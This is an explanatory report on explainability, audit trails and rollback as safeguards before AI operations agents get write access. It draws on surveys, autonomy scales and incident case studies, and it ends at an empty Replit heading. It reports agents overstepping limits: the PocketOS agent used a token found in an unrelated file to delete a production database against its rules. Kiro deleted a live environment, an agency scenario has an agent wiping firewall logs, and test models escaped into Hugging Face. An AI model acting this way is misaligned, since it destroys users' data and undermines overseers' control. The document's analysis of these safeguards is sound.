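# Explainability, Auditability and Rollback as Preconditions for Autonomous AI Operations

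## Autonomous operational actions and the three safeguards

An autonomous operational action is a change to a live computer system that an AI agent chooses and carries out without a person approving it. The agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads measurements and logs, picks what to look at next and, where its permissions allow, restarts a program, redirects traffic, edits a configuration or deletes a resource. Write access is permission to change a system rather than only read from it. Many engineers want three safeguards in place before an agent gets write access: the agent must be able to explain its actions, the actions must leave a record that other people can check, and someone must be able to undo them. Others believe that thorough testing and tight permissions already provide most of that protection.

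### Running a live service

A shop's website or a bank's payment system runs around the clock on many machines. The people who run it learn of trouble mainly through monitoring, the continuous collection and display of measurements. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook for reliability engineers, recommends four measurements above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). When one of them goes wrong, software sends an alert, and an urgent alert goes to someone's phone as a page. The alert usually reports a symptom, and engineers then have to find the cause. In layered systems, the same problem can be both. Slow database reads, for example, are a symptom to the database team and a cause to the team whose website has slowed down.

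When a service has a problem, the on-call engineer gets the call. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent ones. Engineers have to respond quickly because a service that must be available 99.99% of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes a quarter. The engineer judges how serious the problem is, tries to restore service, calls in other teams if necessary, and afterwards helps write a postmortem, an account of what happened and what to fix. Google counts all events and alerts with the same root cause as one incident, and estimates that each incident takes an average of six hours of work, including the postmortem and repairs.

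*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) reports about 3,000 incidents a day in one cloud network. Its operator and Google probably count incidents differently, but even at a tenth of Google's six hours per incident, the network would need 1,800 hours of skilled work every day. That workload partly explains why large operators want agents.

Engineers also use change management to control what enters the system. A team records each change's purpose and who approved it, checks it before release, tries it on a small share of machines or users (a canary release) and keeps a way to undo it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) points out that tickets and change records often hold the constraints that decide whether an action is safe. An agent that reads only the measurements will miss these constraints. The order of updates also matters,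 because a sequence can pass through an unsafe state before reaching a correct one.

### From scripts to agents

Malik, who works on Microsoft's Azure network, divides the history of this work into five generations. At first, engineers logged in to machines and typed commands. Then they put common repairs into scripts, though a person still chose which script to run and when. Rule-based systems took over that choice for known conditions, but failed silently on conditions that nobody had foreseen. Next came AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations), in which machine learning models spot anomalies and recommend repairs, and people decide whether to act. In the fifth generation, the agent decides and acts. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) sets out an architecture for this stage, in which an organisation raises the agent's authority only in increments.

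*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian et al., 2026) distinguishes agents from earlier AIOps models by how they choose their steps, not by their fluent language. Earlier models follow the same path for every incident, from prepared input to score or ranking, while an agent selects its next query or action based on what it has found so far. This matters for safety because an engineer can read a script in advance and know what it will do, whereas an agent's steps are determined only as it runs and may differ the next time on the same prompt.

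### A slow checkout

Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout service. Ten minutes later, customers wait eight seconds for a page that used to load in one. A billing system and an email service use checkout's output to charge the card and send a confirmation for each completed order. An agent with write access to checkout and its database receives an alert about the delay.

Zhao and colleagues describe how a very similar slowdown can arise. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. As memory fills, the program pauses more and more often to reclaim it, which slows payment calls. Checkout then retries those calls, and the added traffic slows everything further. If the shop has this kind of fault, the agent can respond in at least four ways.

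- Rolling back the release removes the cause, along with anything else that has shipped since. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, an account of Google's practice, warn that when dozens of changes follow in quick succession, returning to the last good version may strip out bug fixes and security patches.
- Shifting traffic to another data centre buys time. It is a low-risk move on a quiet afternoon and a dangerous one at a regional peak.
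- Restarting the servers clears the memory, and latency falls for a while, but the fault remains.
- Altering the database, say by deleting a backlog of half-finished orders, may look like the quickest relief and is the hardest to take back.

An **explanation** is an account of the evidence and reasons for an action, given before or after it. In this example, the explanation might be that the release should be rolled back because latency rose soon after it, memory use has climbed ever since, and the old version showed neither problem. Explanations are often based on the reasoning trace, the text the model writes while working out what to do, but they can also have other sources. A coherent explanation can still rest on a wrong diagnosis.

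An **audit record** is a log kept outside the agent's control that shows who did what, when, with what authority and with what effect. An agent that can edit the log can erase evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes an agent that installs software patches. An insider asks it to apply an update and clean up the firewall logs. Its permissions cover both, so it destroys the evidence. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs. In another scenario, an attacker works through a trusted agent's identity and the log entries look legitimate, so a record also needs to show on whose authority the agent acted.

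**Rollback** returns a system to an earlier state after an action. The shop can roll back the faulty release or something the agent did, such as the traffic shift. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only once latency is back within its target and the downstream queues have cleared. Restoring checkout does not undo external effects, such as card charges and emails already sent. A refund is a compensating action, which offsets the charge without erasing it.

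The **blast radius** of an action is the set of systems and users it can affect if it goes wrong. Restarting one checkout server out of forty affects a few customers, while a bad database change can affect every order. A **cross-system effect** is a disruption that an action in one system causes in another. For example, if the agent restarts checkout while orders are in progress, customers may press the button again, and some orders may reach billing twice. Billing, working as designed, then charges those customers twice, and the email service sends two confirmations, even though the agent acted on neither system.

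An **approval gate**, finally, is a point at which an action waits for a person's consent.

### Before, during and after the action

The six agencies place human control at several points in an agent's work: people approve decisions, monitor tasks and can interrupt them as they run, and can audit and reverse them afterwards. Google's engineers have built technical controls for the same stages. Before an action, their systems require a dry run, which reports what would change without changing it. They also check that the action addresses an open incident and does not conflict with another change under way. If the risk looks high, the software stops the agent from proceeding alone and refers the decision to an engineer. During the action, rate limits restrict the agent, and an emergency button lets staff pause all agent actions in progress. Afterwards, the software polls the system to check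 whether the repair worked.

The three safeguards act at different points in this timeline. An explanation can help beforehand, if a person reads it at an approval gate and rejects the action, or afterwards, in the postmortem. An audit record helps mostly afterwards, although a live feed of it can prompt someone to stop the agent. Rollback can shorten the period of damage, but on its own it can't prevent damage that occurs before a person or an automatic check triggers it. If the agent's restart produces duplicate orders and the team reverses it within five minutes, billing has still had five minutes of duplicates.

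Requiring approval can prevent errors, but it takes time. An engineer who takes the usual five minutes to respond has used more than a third of the 13 minutes of downtime that a service with 99.99% availability is allowed per quarter. The agencies therefore reserve mandatory approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets or the deletion of critical records. They also insist that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

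### The ladder of autonomy

An agent's autonomy level is how much of the monitoring, investigating, approving and acting an organisation hands over to it. Several published scales number these levels differently, so it is safer to refer to a level by name than by number. At level 3 of Google's scale, for example, an agent acts without approval in well-defined cases, while at level 3 of Zhao and colleagues' scale it acts only with approval.

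| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Papapanagiotou and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Bilal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistance | Summarises evidence, suggests causes and repairs | Choose and carry out every step | L1 | L1 | Copilot |
| Read-only investigation | Chooses its own queries, reaches a diagnosis | Judge the diagnosis, make every change | L1 | L2 | Analyst |
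| Approved action | Prepares a change and carries it out after consent | Approve each change | L2 | L3 | Planner–executor |
| Bounded autonomy | Carries out certain kinds of change within fixed limits | Set the limits, review exceptions | L3 | L4 | Closed loop |
| Unsupervised action | Plans and carries out whole repairs, including unfamiliar ones | Set policy, intervene if needed | L4 | – | – |

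The matches are approximate. Write access begins at approved action, and autonomous operational action begins one level higher, at bounded autonomy. In the shop, an investigating agent would compare memory use under the two releases and identify the new one as the cause. With approved action, it would also prepare the rollback and wait for approval. Under bounded autonomy, it could, for example, roll back any checkout release less than an hour old, but it could not act on the database. An unsupervised agent could try a restart, roll back the release if that failed, and then start repairing orders. Google already runs agents at the approved and bounded levels.

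A high autonomy level does not imply a capable agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. A capable agent can regularly stop to consult the user, and a weaker one can run alone on a simple, well-defined task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework from a large enterprise, likewise rates capability on a separate scale. An organisation can also lower an agent's autonomy level. Zhao and colleagues would return an agent to watching live incidents without write access if, for instance, its measurements changed or it attempted more unsupported actions.

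Bilal and colleagues write the obligations at each level *k* as a contract, *C*ₖ = (*T*ₖ, *R*ₖ, *G*ₖ, *U*ₖ, *B*ₖ). *T* is the set of tools the agent may use, *R* the evidence it must gather before it concludes or acts, *G* the gates it cannot bypass, *U* the duties of staged release, rollback and audit, and *B* its budgets of cost, time and risk. For a shop agent with bounded autonomy, *T* might contain the release rollback and the traffic switch, *R* a comparison of the two releases, *G* a passed dry run, *U* a trial on one server and a signed log entry, and *B* one action every ten minutes. Under the risk budget, the probability that a proposed change breaks a policy, or a property the system must always keep, has to stay below a threshold ε. Somebody must estimate that probability from tests on a stated range of incidents, because the formula supplies no value for ε. The contract is a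 template for design and reporting, and Bilal and colleagues present the rule behind it as qualitative.

### The precondition claim and its rival

The precondition claim holds that explanation, audit record and rollback must all exist before an agent gets write access. Official guidance comes close to this. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test, with their usual safeguards off, had escaped the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by urging organisations to keep agents' decisions visible and ensure they can review, audit and, "where necessary", reverse agents' actions. The six agencies' joint guidance calls governance, accountability, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" and ranks reversibility above efficiency. The Australian government's own standard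 for agentic systems, in its *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, adds kill switches and a return to the last known safe state. Bilal and colleagues treat the claim as a matter of degree, with each step up the ladder acceptable only if evidence, gates, rollback and audit grow stronger with it.

The rival claim is that tested reliability and hard limits on permissions are enough. Malik makes part of this argument. In his fifth generation, safety comes from bounded authority, a contained blast radius, trust that grows with results, and automated rollback, with no person approving actions. He lists unease about opaque AI reasoning among the obstacles to adoption, under the heading of trust. Google's engineers want infrastructure tools that cannot take down production on their own, whoever calls them. Such a limit holds even when the agent's explanation is wrong and nobody has read the log. Zhao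 and colleagues would grant authority based on verified recovery and measured side effects, and give no credit for fluent explanations.

Malik also reports that agents resolved 96.6% of qualifying incidents without human intervention, that the average repair time for those incidents fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes, and that no autonomous action caused an incident in the two most severe classes. These results are good evidence that bounded autonomy can work, but they don't settle the dispute. They cover only the kinds of incident that the operator had judged suitable (12 at first, 47 six months later). Malik also requires rollback and comprehensive audit logs alongside the limits at this stage, so the safety record doesn't show which of these safeguards were necessary.

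Few people, then, defend the rival claim without qualification. The main disagreements are about explanation and whether a person must approve actions first. Executives' priorities include safeguards favored by both sides. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports a survey in which 76.1% of 370 respondents rated transparent audit trails critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic blocks on agents that break policy.

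The duplicate orders are a problem for both camps. Limiting the agent's permissions to checkout does not prevent the double charges, because billing makes them from data that checkout is supposed to send. Restoring checkout does not cancel them either. An explanation would help only if the agent, or the engineer reading it, had considered billing before the restart.

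## Surveys and interviews: what practitioners ask for

In surveys, engineers overwhelmingly say they want explanations from AI tools. They are more divided over whether those tools should act without approval, and few researchers have asked them about rollback.

Grafana Labs' *4th annual Observability Survey*, one of the largest recent surveys, collected 1,363 responses between October 2025 and January 2026. Grafana Labs sells software for observability, the practice of working out what is happening inside a system from its measurements and logs. It recruited respondents through its own website, newsletters, social media and events, as well as at other conferences, so the sample probably leans towards people who already follow the company.

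### Explanations and autonomous action

Grafana asked, "How important is it to you that AI tools explain their reasoning", and gave sources, query logic and confidence levels as examples. 95% of respondents called it important. That figure combines four answers, from "somewhat important" to "critical". It shows that very few respondents are indifferent to explanations, but not how many would reject an agent that couldn't give them. The question also covered AI tools in general, including those that only draw charts or write queries.

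Asked separately about AI taking autonomous actions, such as automatic repairs, 77% of respondents saw value, 15% did not yet trust AI to do it, and 8% saw no value. According to Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026), only 49% called autonomous action very valuable or critical, which leaves 28% who called it somewhat valuable. Distrust was at least three times as common as for any other use of AI in the survey, such as forecasting or finding causes.

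In *Explainability Is the New Battleground in AI-Powered Observability*, which promotes the results, Grafana Labs vice-president Chipouras argues that the vendors who take explainability seriously will win the market. He changes the wording, describing the 77% as people who "support AI taking autonomous actions". But an engineer can see the value of a system that repairs itself and still refuse to switch it on this year.

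Explanations may matter most to people who distrust AI. Grafana Labs found that sceptics were the most likely to call explained reasoning critical, while people who saw no value in AI were the least likely to think it important. Better explanations could therefore win over some of the 15% who were sceptical, but probably few of the 8% who saw no value. When asked what would stop them using AI for critical tasks, the people who saw no value in autonomous action most often chose AI "breaking too much or not adapting" (31%), a reliability problem that explanations would not fix.

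### Developers and production changes

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of 860 developers at Microsoft. They answered open questions about where AI should play the biggest role in each kind of work, what it should not handle, and why. Such answers can show where people would limit AI's role, while rating scales show only how popular an idea is. Of the 101 people who gave substantive answers about infrastructure and operations, about 41% wanted help making sense of alerts and incidents, for example by having AI gather the relevant logs and recent changes. Another 34% wanted help with the pipelines that build and release software.

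These developers wanted a person to control every change to production, the live system that customers use. One wrote that AI should have no permission "to do anything but read and alert". They did not want AI to make emergency decisions, change security policy or perform rollbacks on its own. They included rollback because it also changes production, and one developer considered such actions too risky without a person to weigh the context and likely impact. The respondents would presumably still want rollback to be available, with a person deciding when to use it. Bounded autonomy would break their rule because it allows an agent to roll back a faulty checkout release by itself.

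Choudhuri and colleagues give percentages for the tools that developers wanted, but cite only individual quotations as evidence for the ban on autonomous production changes, so it is unclear how many of the 101 developers would insist on it.

In a follow-up a year later, *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) turned the 860 developers' answers into guidelines and showed them to 258 other developers at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer. Eighty-four people rated the guidelines on operations. Excluding those who were unsure, 86% wanted to adopt a rule that prohibits AI from modifying production on its own. Even more supported two guidelines that allow AI to be used under a condition. 97% would let AI automate routine operations if every recommendation came with a traceable explanation and a sign of its uncertainty, and 94% would let it write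 infrastructure configurations if it showed a readable diff, a list of the exact changes, before making them.

AI models improved greatly between the two surveys, so the boundary does not seem to depend only on agents' limitations in 2025. Many respondents cited accountability, and one said that "a computer cannot be held accountable". Still, people can easily agree with a sensible-sounding prohibition in a questionnaire, and only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers who received the second survey responded. One dissenting participant wanted agents to have their own identities and access to production, so long as a person stayed in control.

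### On-call engineers

*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) reports interviews with six on-call engineers at one company about a diagnostic agent of the same name. The agent investigates faults in Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many machines, and posts a report in the team's chat channel. It has no write access. The engineers ranged from one who handled about 30 incidents a month to a manager who saw only the aftermath.

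All six participants used ARGUS's diagnosis to form their first hypothesis but doubted its recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". Their doubts had some basis. ARGUS named the correct cause in all ten staged faults, but reviewers judged two of its ten sets of fixes unusable. In one of those two, it correctly found that a container image (the packaged program that Kubernetes runs) did not exist, but then proposed a command that searched the wrong registry for it. An engineer who approved the command because the diagnosis was correct would have approved a useless step.

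The engineers wanted to extend trust in stages. The agent would begin with read-only access and gain more after a run of correct output. It could then run commands from an approved list, and later make changes that can only narrow access. None of the engineers proposed full autonomy, and they also favoured workflows in which a person approves each change before the agent carries it out.

Four of the six participants found the reports too dense to read under stress, and participants asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top. ARGUS also attaches a confidence label, which its software calculates from how much evidence the agent collected, so the label can be high even when the diagnosis is wrong. Two engineers found the label useful, while three ignored it or thought it harmful. One of the three feared that high confidence early in an incident would mislead the team.

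The agent saved the most time on unfamiliar systems, 20 to 30 minutes compared with two to five on routine faults. But an engineer who doesn't know a system is also less able to notice when an explanation of it is wrong. Six people at one company can't show how common these views are, though their agreement on the fixes is notable because their jobs differ so much.

### Executives and managers

Executives tend to think about whole fleets of agents. Most of the 370 executives surveyed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* wanted automatic blocks and audit trails, and 40% called human oversight of high-impact decisions "highly critical". The totals for blocks and audit trails also include executives who answered only "critical", so the lower figure for oversight doesn't show that it was less popular.

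Two employees of Credo AI, a vendor of AI governance software, wrote the paper and also interviewed ten governance specialists. These specialists worried less about a single bad command than about chains of agents and borrowed permissions. One, who works in healthcare, described how a person with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague without that access. The colleague could then reach the records through the agent. Others feared that a change to one agent would affect others further along the chain in ways nobody could trace.

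Dynatrace's *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point* reports a survey of 919 leaders responsible for their companies' AI agents. They said that people verify 69% of the agents' decisions, and only 13% said they rely exclusively on fully autonomous agents. The most common obstacle was security and privacy (52%), while 45% named the difficulty of defining when an agent may act alone and 42% named limited real-time visibility into what agents do. For IT work, respondents expect an even split between supervised and autonomous operation in the long term. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, concludes from the survey that companies need monitoring as a "control plane" for agents. That may be right, but the security and privacy result could also support a case for access controls.

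*SRE teams take on wider AI oversight in production* (Tarre, 2026) reports Dynatrace's findings on reliability and platform teams, also from 919 leaders. Half of the reliability engineers surveyed already use AI tools for automated incident response. The same teams put visibility and human oversight ahead of broader automation.

These studies asked executives and engineers different questions, so they can't show exactly how far apart the two groups are. Grafana's survey allows a few direct comparisons. Directors of engineering were the most likely to consider AI features important when choosing a tool (27%), and members of platform teams, who run the shared infrastructure, were the least likely (10%). At companies with up to 100 employees, 35% distrusted autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. Grafana Labs doesn't explain this gap, but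 large companies may have more staff and tooling to contain a mistake, or they may have more incidents to handle.

### Asking about rollback

The closest thing to a direct question about rollback comes from a survey of developers who use AI coding agents. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of these developers in August and September 2026, about 38% of whom worked on production systems. They recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. One open question asked what would make respondents willing to give agents more autonomy. The researchers sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could count in several.

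| What would earn an agent more autonomy | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Reliable: gets the work right and checks it | 66% |
| Observable: shows what it does and why | 35% |
| Bounded: works within permissions and approval points | 34% |
| Reversible: people can limit or undo its mistakes | 19% |

These percentages look low beside Grafana's 95%, but people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. Many more would probably have welcomed rollback if the researchers had offered it as an option. The ranking of the categories is more informative than the percentages. Reversibility came up about half as often as observability, even though its category also includes sandboxes, closed environments that contain a mistake without reversing it. Reliability led by a wide margin, which fits the rival claim that tested reliability and tight permissions are enough, though 59% of answers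 mentioned at least one of the other three categories.

In the second survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, 92% wanted to adopt AI that creates and updates work items, such as status reports, provided every change stayed easy to review and undo. The statement they rated did not cover live operations, where a mistake such as a deleted database is much harder to reverse than a wrong status report. Participants in these studies did not have to say how quickly a rollback should work, who should test it or what to do when it fails.

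### The demands in concrete form

Practitioners' requests are fairly specific. The rows below draw on survey items, interview comments and open answers, so some have much more support than others.

| Safeguard | Demand | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Cite evidence for every claim, and state assumptions and uncertainty | Choudhuri and colleagues, second survey (99% would adopt) |
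| Explanation | Show the exact change before making it | Choudhuri and colleagues, second survey (94%) |
| Explanation | Open with a short summary that an engineer can read under stress | On-call engineers interviewed by Senja and colleagues |
| Audit record | Keep a lasting log of actions that people can review | A developer surveyed by Wu and colleagues |
| Audit record | Record the steps and tool calls behind each decision, and the permissions in force at the time | Interviews in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* |
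| Audit record | List every agent with its owner, and map what it connects to | Interviews in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* |
| Audit record | Label what AI produced | Choudhuri and colleagues, second survey (81%) |
| Rollback | Make every change cleanly reversible, with checkpoints to return to | Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues |
| Rollback | Keep irreversible and data-destroying actions out of automated workflows | Choudhuri and colleagues, first survey |
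| Rollback | Leave the decision to roll back production to a person | Choudhuri and colleagues, first survey |

Developers disagreed most about labelling. Some thought it would help reviewers, while others feared that colleagues would use the label to disown bad code.

Practitioners also ask for protections outside the three safeguards, including automatic blocks, minimal permissions and a kill switch. Most of these are the hard limits that the rival claim relies on. Survey respondents seem to want both kinds of protection and rarely treat them as alternatives.

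None of the demands in the table would cancel the shop's duplicate charges. A map of connections comes closest to preventing them, because it could show the agent or the engineer that billing depends on checkout. But the governance specialists had in mind a map of agents and their tools, which might leave out billing because it is an ordinary program in this example.

### Stated wishes and actual habits

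People don't always use the safeguards they ask for. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers said they require approval or warnings before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without looking closely. The seven kinds included destructive commands and changes to production configurations, and between 21% and 36% of respondents often approved each kind this way. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

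Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved some kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely than other developers to often approve actions this way (70% versus 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

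Some of this has innocent explanations. A quick approval can be sensible when the action is familiar and harmless, and 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers also described planning work with the agent and setting deny lists of things it must not do. But the pattern casts doubt on Dynatrace's figure that people verify 69% of decisions, because a manager may count a decision as verified when an engineer has only clicked "approve".

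Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production configurations without scrutiny. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs made them more careful, since careful people may simply read more diffs. Still, the finding lends some support to the demand for a readable list of changes, which gives the approver something specific to check.

Writing code also differs from handling a live incident, where the pressure to approve is greater. Bilal and colleagues warn that approval can fail because of fatigue, misplaced trust or lack of time. In their May 2026 review, they found no study focused mainly on how people work with an operational agent over a long period. The best evidence on approval habits therefore comes from programmers rather than on-call engineers.

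Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities explained about 2%. An organisation that lets each engineer choose will probably end up with very different levels of protection for the same kind of work. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions.

### Should an agent answer the page first?

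Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, believes that practitioners' caution is out of date. He has a commercial interest in this view because he is building a company on it. He argues that teams set alert thresholds high because each page may wake an engineer, so they ignore weak signals that later become outages, whereas an agent can investigate every odd signal at little cost. He adds that other agents write code so quickly that the time people need to diagnose failures now limits how fast a team can release software. Tane would therefore have agents respond first, closing false alarms, investigating real ones and fixing what they can. They would page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled.

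Tane's proposal is more cautious than its title. He wants an investigation to end in a pull request, a proposed code change with the whole chain of evidence attached, which an engineer accepts or rejects. That amounts to an explanation and an approval gate. His process diagram allows some fixes to run automatically, but he advises teams to start by giving the agent read-only access and one noisy alert, and to count for two weeks how often engineers reach a conclusion that the agent missed.

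A day later, Lorin Hochstein replied on his blog about software failures with *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He agrees that agents will resolve many incidents. But he regards an on-call agent as a control system, and argues that a control system must itself be complex to handle many situations, which makes the combined system's behaviour harder to predict. He cites aviation accidents such as Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as examples of complex control systems behaving unexpectedly. He also cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they pursued their goal in a way that no reasonable colleague would. He expects more capable models to be harder to reason about.

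Hochstein fears that agents will try to resolve an incident that is too hard for them and make it worse. Engineers would join only after several failed attempts. They would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents had done since, perhaps while the agents kept making changes. This is a prediction, and he names no incident in which it has happened. The OpenAI case supports his point about surprising behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about an agent on an ordinary on-call rota with its safeguards switched on.

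Tane and Hochstein differ mainly over whether an agent will recognise in time that it cannot fix a problem. Tane assumes that it will call for help, while Hochstein worries that it will keep trying. Requiring every repair to wait as a pull request would stop an agent from making one failed change after another, provided that the engineer reads each request before accepting it. Tane's two-week comparison would not settle the disagreement, because it tests only the agent's conclusions. To test Hochstein's worry, a team would have to give the agent faults it cannot fix, in a copy of the system, and count the changes it makes before paging someone.

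## Incident reports: when AI agents damaged live systems

In the three best-known cases of an AI agent damaging a live system, the agent tried to fix a fairly small problem and deleted something a service depended on. Hochstein fears a similar failure, in which an agent makes an existing outage worse, whereas these agents caused the trouble themselves. All three were coding tools rather than on-call agents, but each took an operational action on its own.

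### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts other companies' software. PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, an AI coding tool, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

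1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across credentials that did not match.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in a file unrelated to its task.
4. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also permitted deletions anywhere in the account.
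5. The agent sent one delete command, and Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. According to Crane, its backups sat on the same volume and went with it.

The deletion took nine seconds on the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026. Crane described it as having happened the previous afternoon in a post he published that Saturday, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page gives the same date.

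The length of the outage is less certain. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, gives it as 30 hours. In Crane's post, though, 30 hours is how long Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. Crane does not say when service resumed. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the missing three months of data were recovered on the Sunday, so the records were incomplete for about two days.

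Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up its own. He implies that Railway restored the data from these copies. The delete command had also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Most of the two days was therefore spent establishing that a usable copy existed.

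Railway already had a rollback for this kind of mistake, but only in its dashboard. When someone deleted a volume there, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could cancel. The same command sent by a program took effect immediately. If the delay had also applied to programs, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion as soon as somebody noticed it, which would have shortened the harm from days to perhaps minutes.

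Railway has since extended the delay to deletions by programs and to backups, but the protection may still depend on the exact command. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026), a Railway customer, asked the company's support forum for help in May 2026 after accidentally replacing a volume. The reply mentioned the 48-hour grace period for deleted volumes but apparently offered no similar way to recover a wiped volume, although the customer loses the data in both cases.

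The agent explained its action only when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, too late to prevent the deletion. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the volume was shared, and had broken a rule against destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession. The answer is a useful lead for a postmortem, but the model generated it after the event, so it may not match what led the agent to send the command.

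If the agent had needed an engineer to read its explanation and approve the deletion, the engineer might have stopped it because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. But the agent would probably have described the target as a staging volume, since it had guessed that it was one. A dry run listing the volume's contents and the services that used it would have been a better warning.

An audit record would not have prevented the harm, and it might have described it poorly. Railway's software treated the command like any other request with a valid token. A log based on that token would point to PocketOS and would not show that an agent had taken the token from an unrelated file.

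Tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion, which supports the rival claim. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but PocketOS needed one that could only change domains. Information Age reported that when critics suggested Crane had given the agent too much access, he answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". The damage an agent can do evidently includes whatever any key it can read allows.

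PocketOS also had a problem across systems, similar to the shop's duplicate charges but caused by the restoration itself. Customers who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the old backup but still in Stripe, a separate payment service, which kept billing them. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Recovering the full database presumably removed most of the mismatch, but it came too late for the rental staff who had met customers on Saturday morning with no record of their bookings.

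### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Amazon case is harder to judge because the company disputes the main published account. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), published in the Financial Times, cites four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let its AI coding tool Kiro make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", presumably the machines, software and settings that a service runs on. A system that customers use to examine their cloud costs was interrupted for 13 hours.

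Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers operating them. The engineers had not required a second person's approval, although they normally would. A senior employee described at least two outages in recent months in which engineers had let an agent resolve an issue by itself, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, saying that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) had given the engineer broader access than expected. The company said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon calls the interruption brief but gives no duration. It was far less serious than the 15-hour AWS outage of October 2025, which the company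 blamed on a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Amazon's comments on the other outage are hard to reconcile. It told the Financial Times that user error was the cause "in both instances" and that the other event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true if the event happened in an internal system, but Amazon has not described the event.

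The two sides disagree less about the December incident than their headlines suggest. Both say that an AI tool was involved and that permissions played a part. The employees say that the tool had the same access as its operator, and Amazon says that this operator had too much. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to. The Financial Times's sources describe a poor choice as well as broad access. The rival claim also depends on hard limits such as permissions, which by Amazon's own account people had set wrongly.

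The missing safeguard was an approval gate. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kiro normally needs sign-off from two people before it changes anything. Without that gate, nobody had to read an explanation of Kiro's plan. If the Financial Times's account is accurate, a short explanation could have prevented this outage, because a second engineer would probably have questioned a plan to delete a live environment.

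Rollback might have shortened the thirteen-hour interruption. Its length suggests that the team had no quick way to recover, though Amazon has not explained how it restored the service. The company must have some record of what Kiro did, because it wrote an internal postmortem. That record may have helped Amazon's engineers, but outsiders cannot use it to settle the dispute.

Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

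### Replit, July 2025

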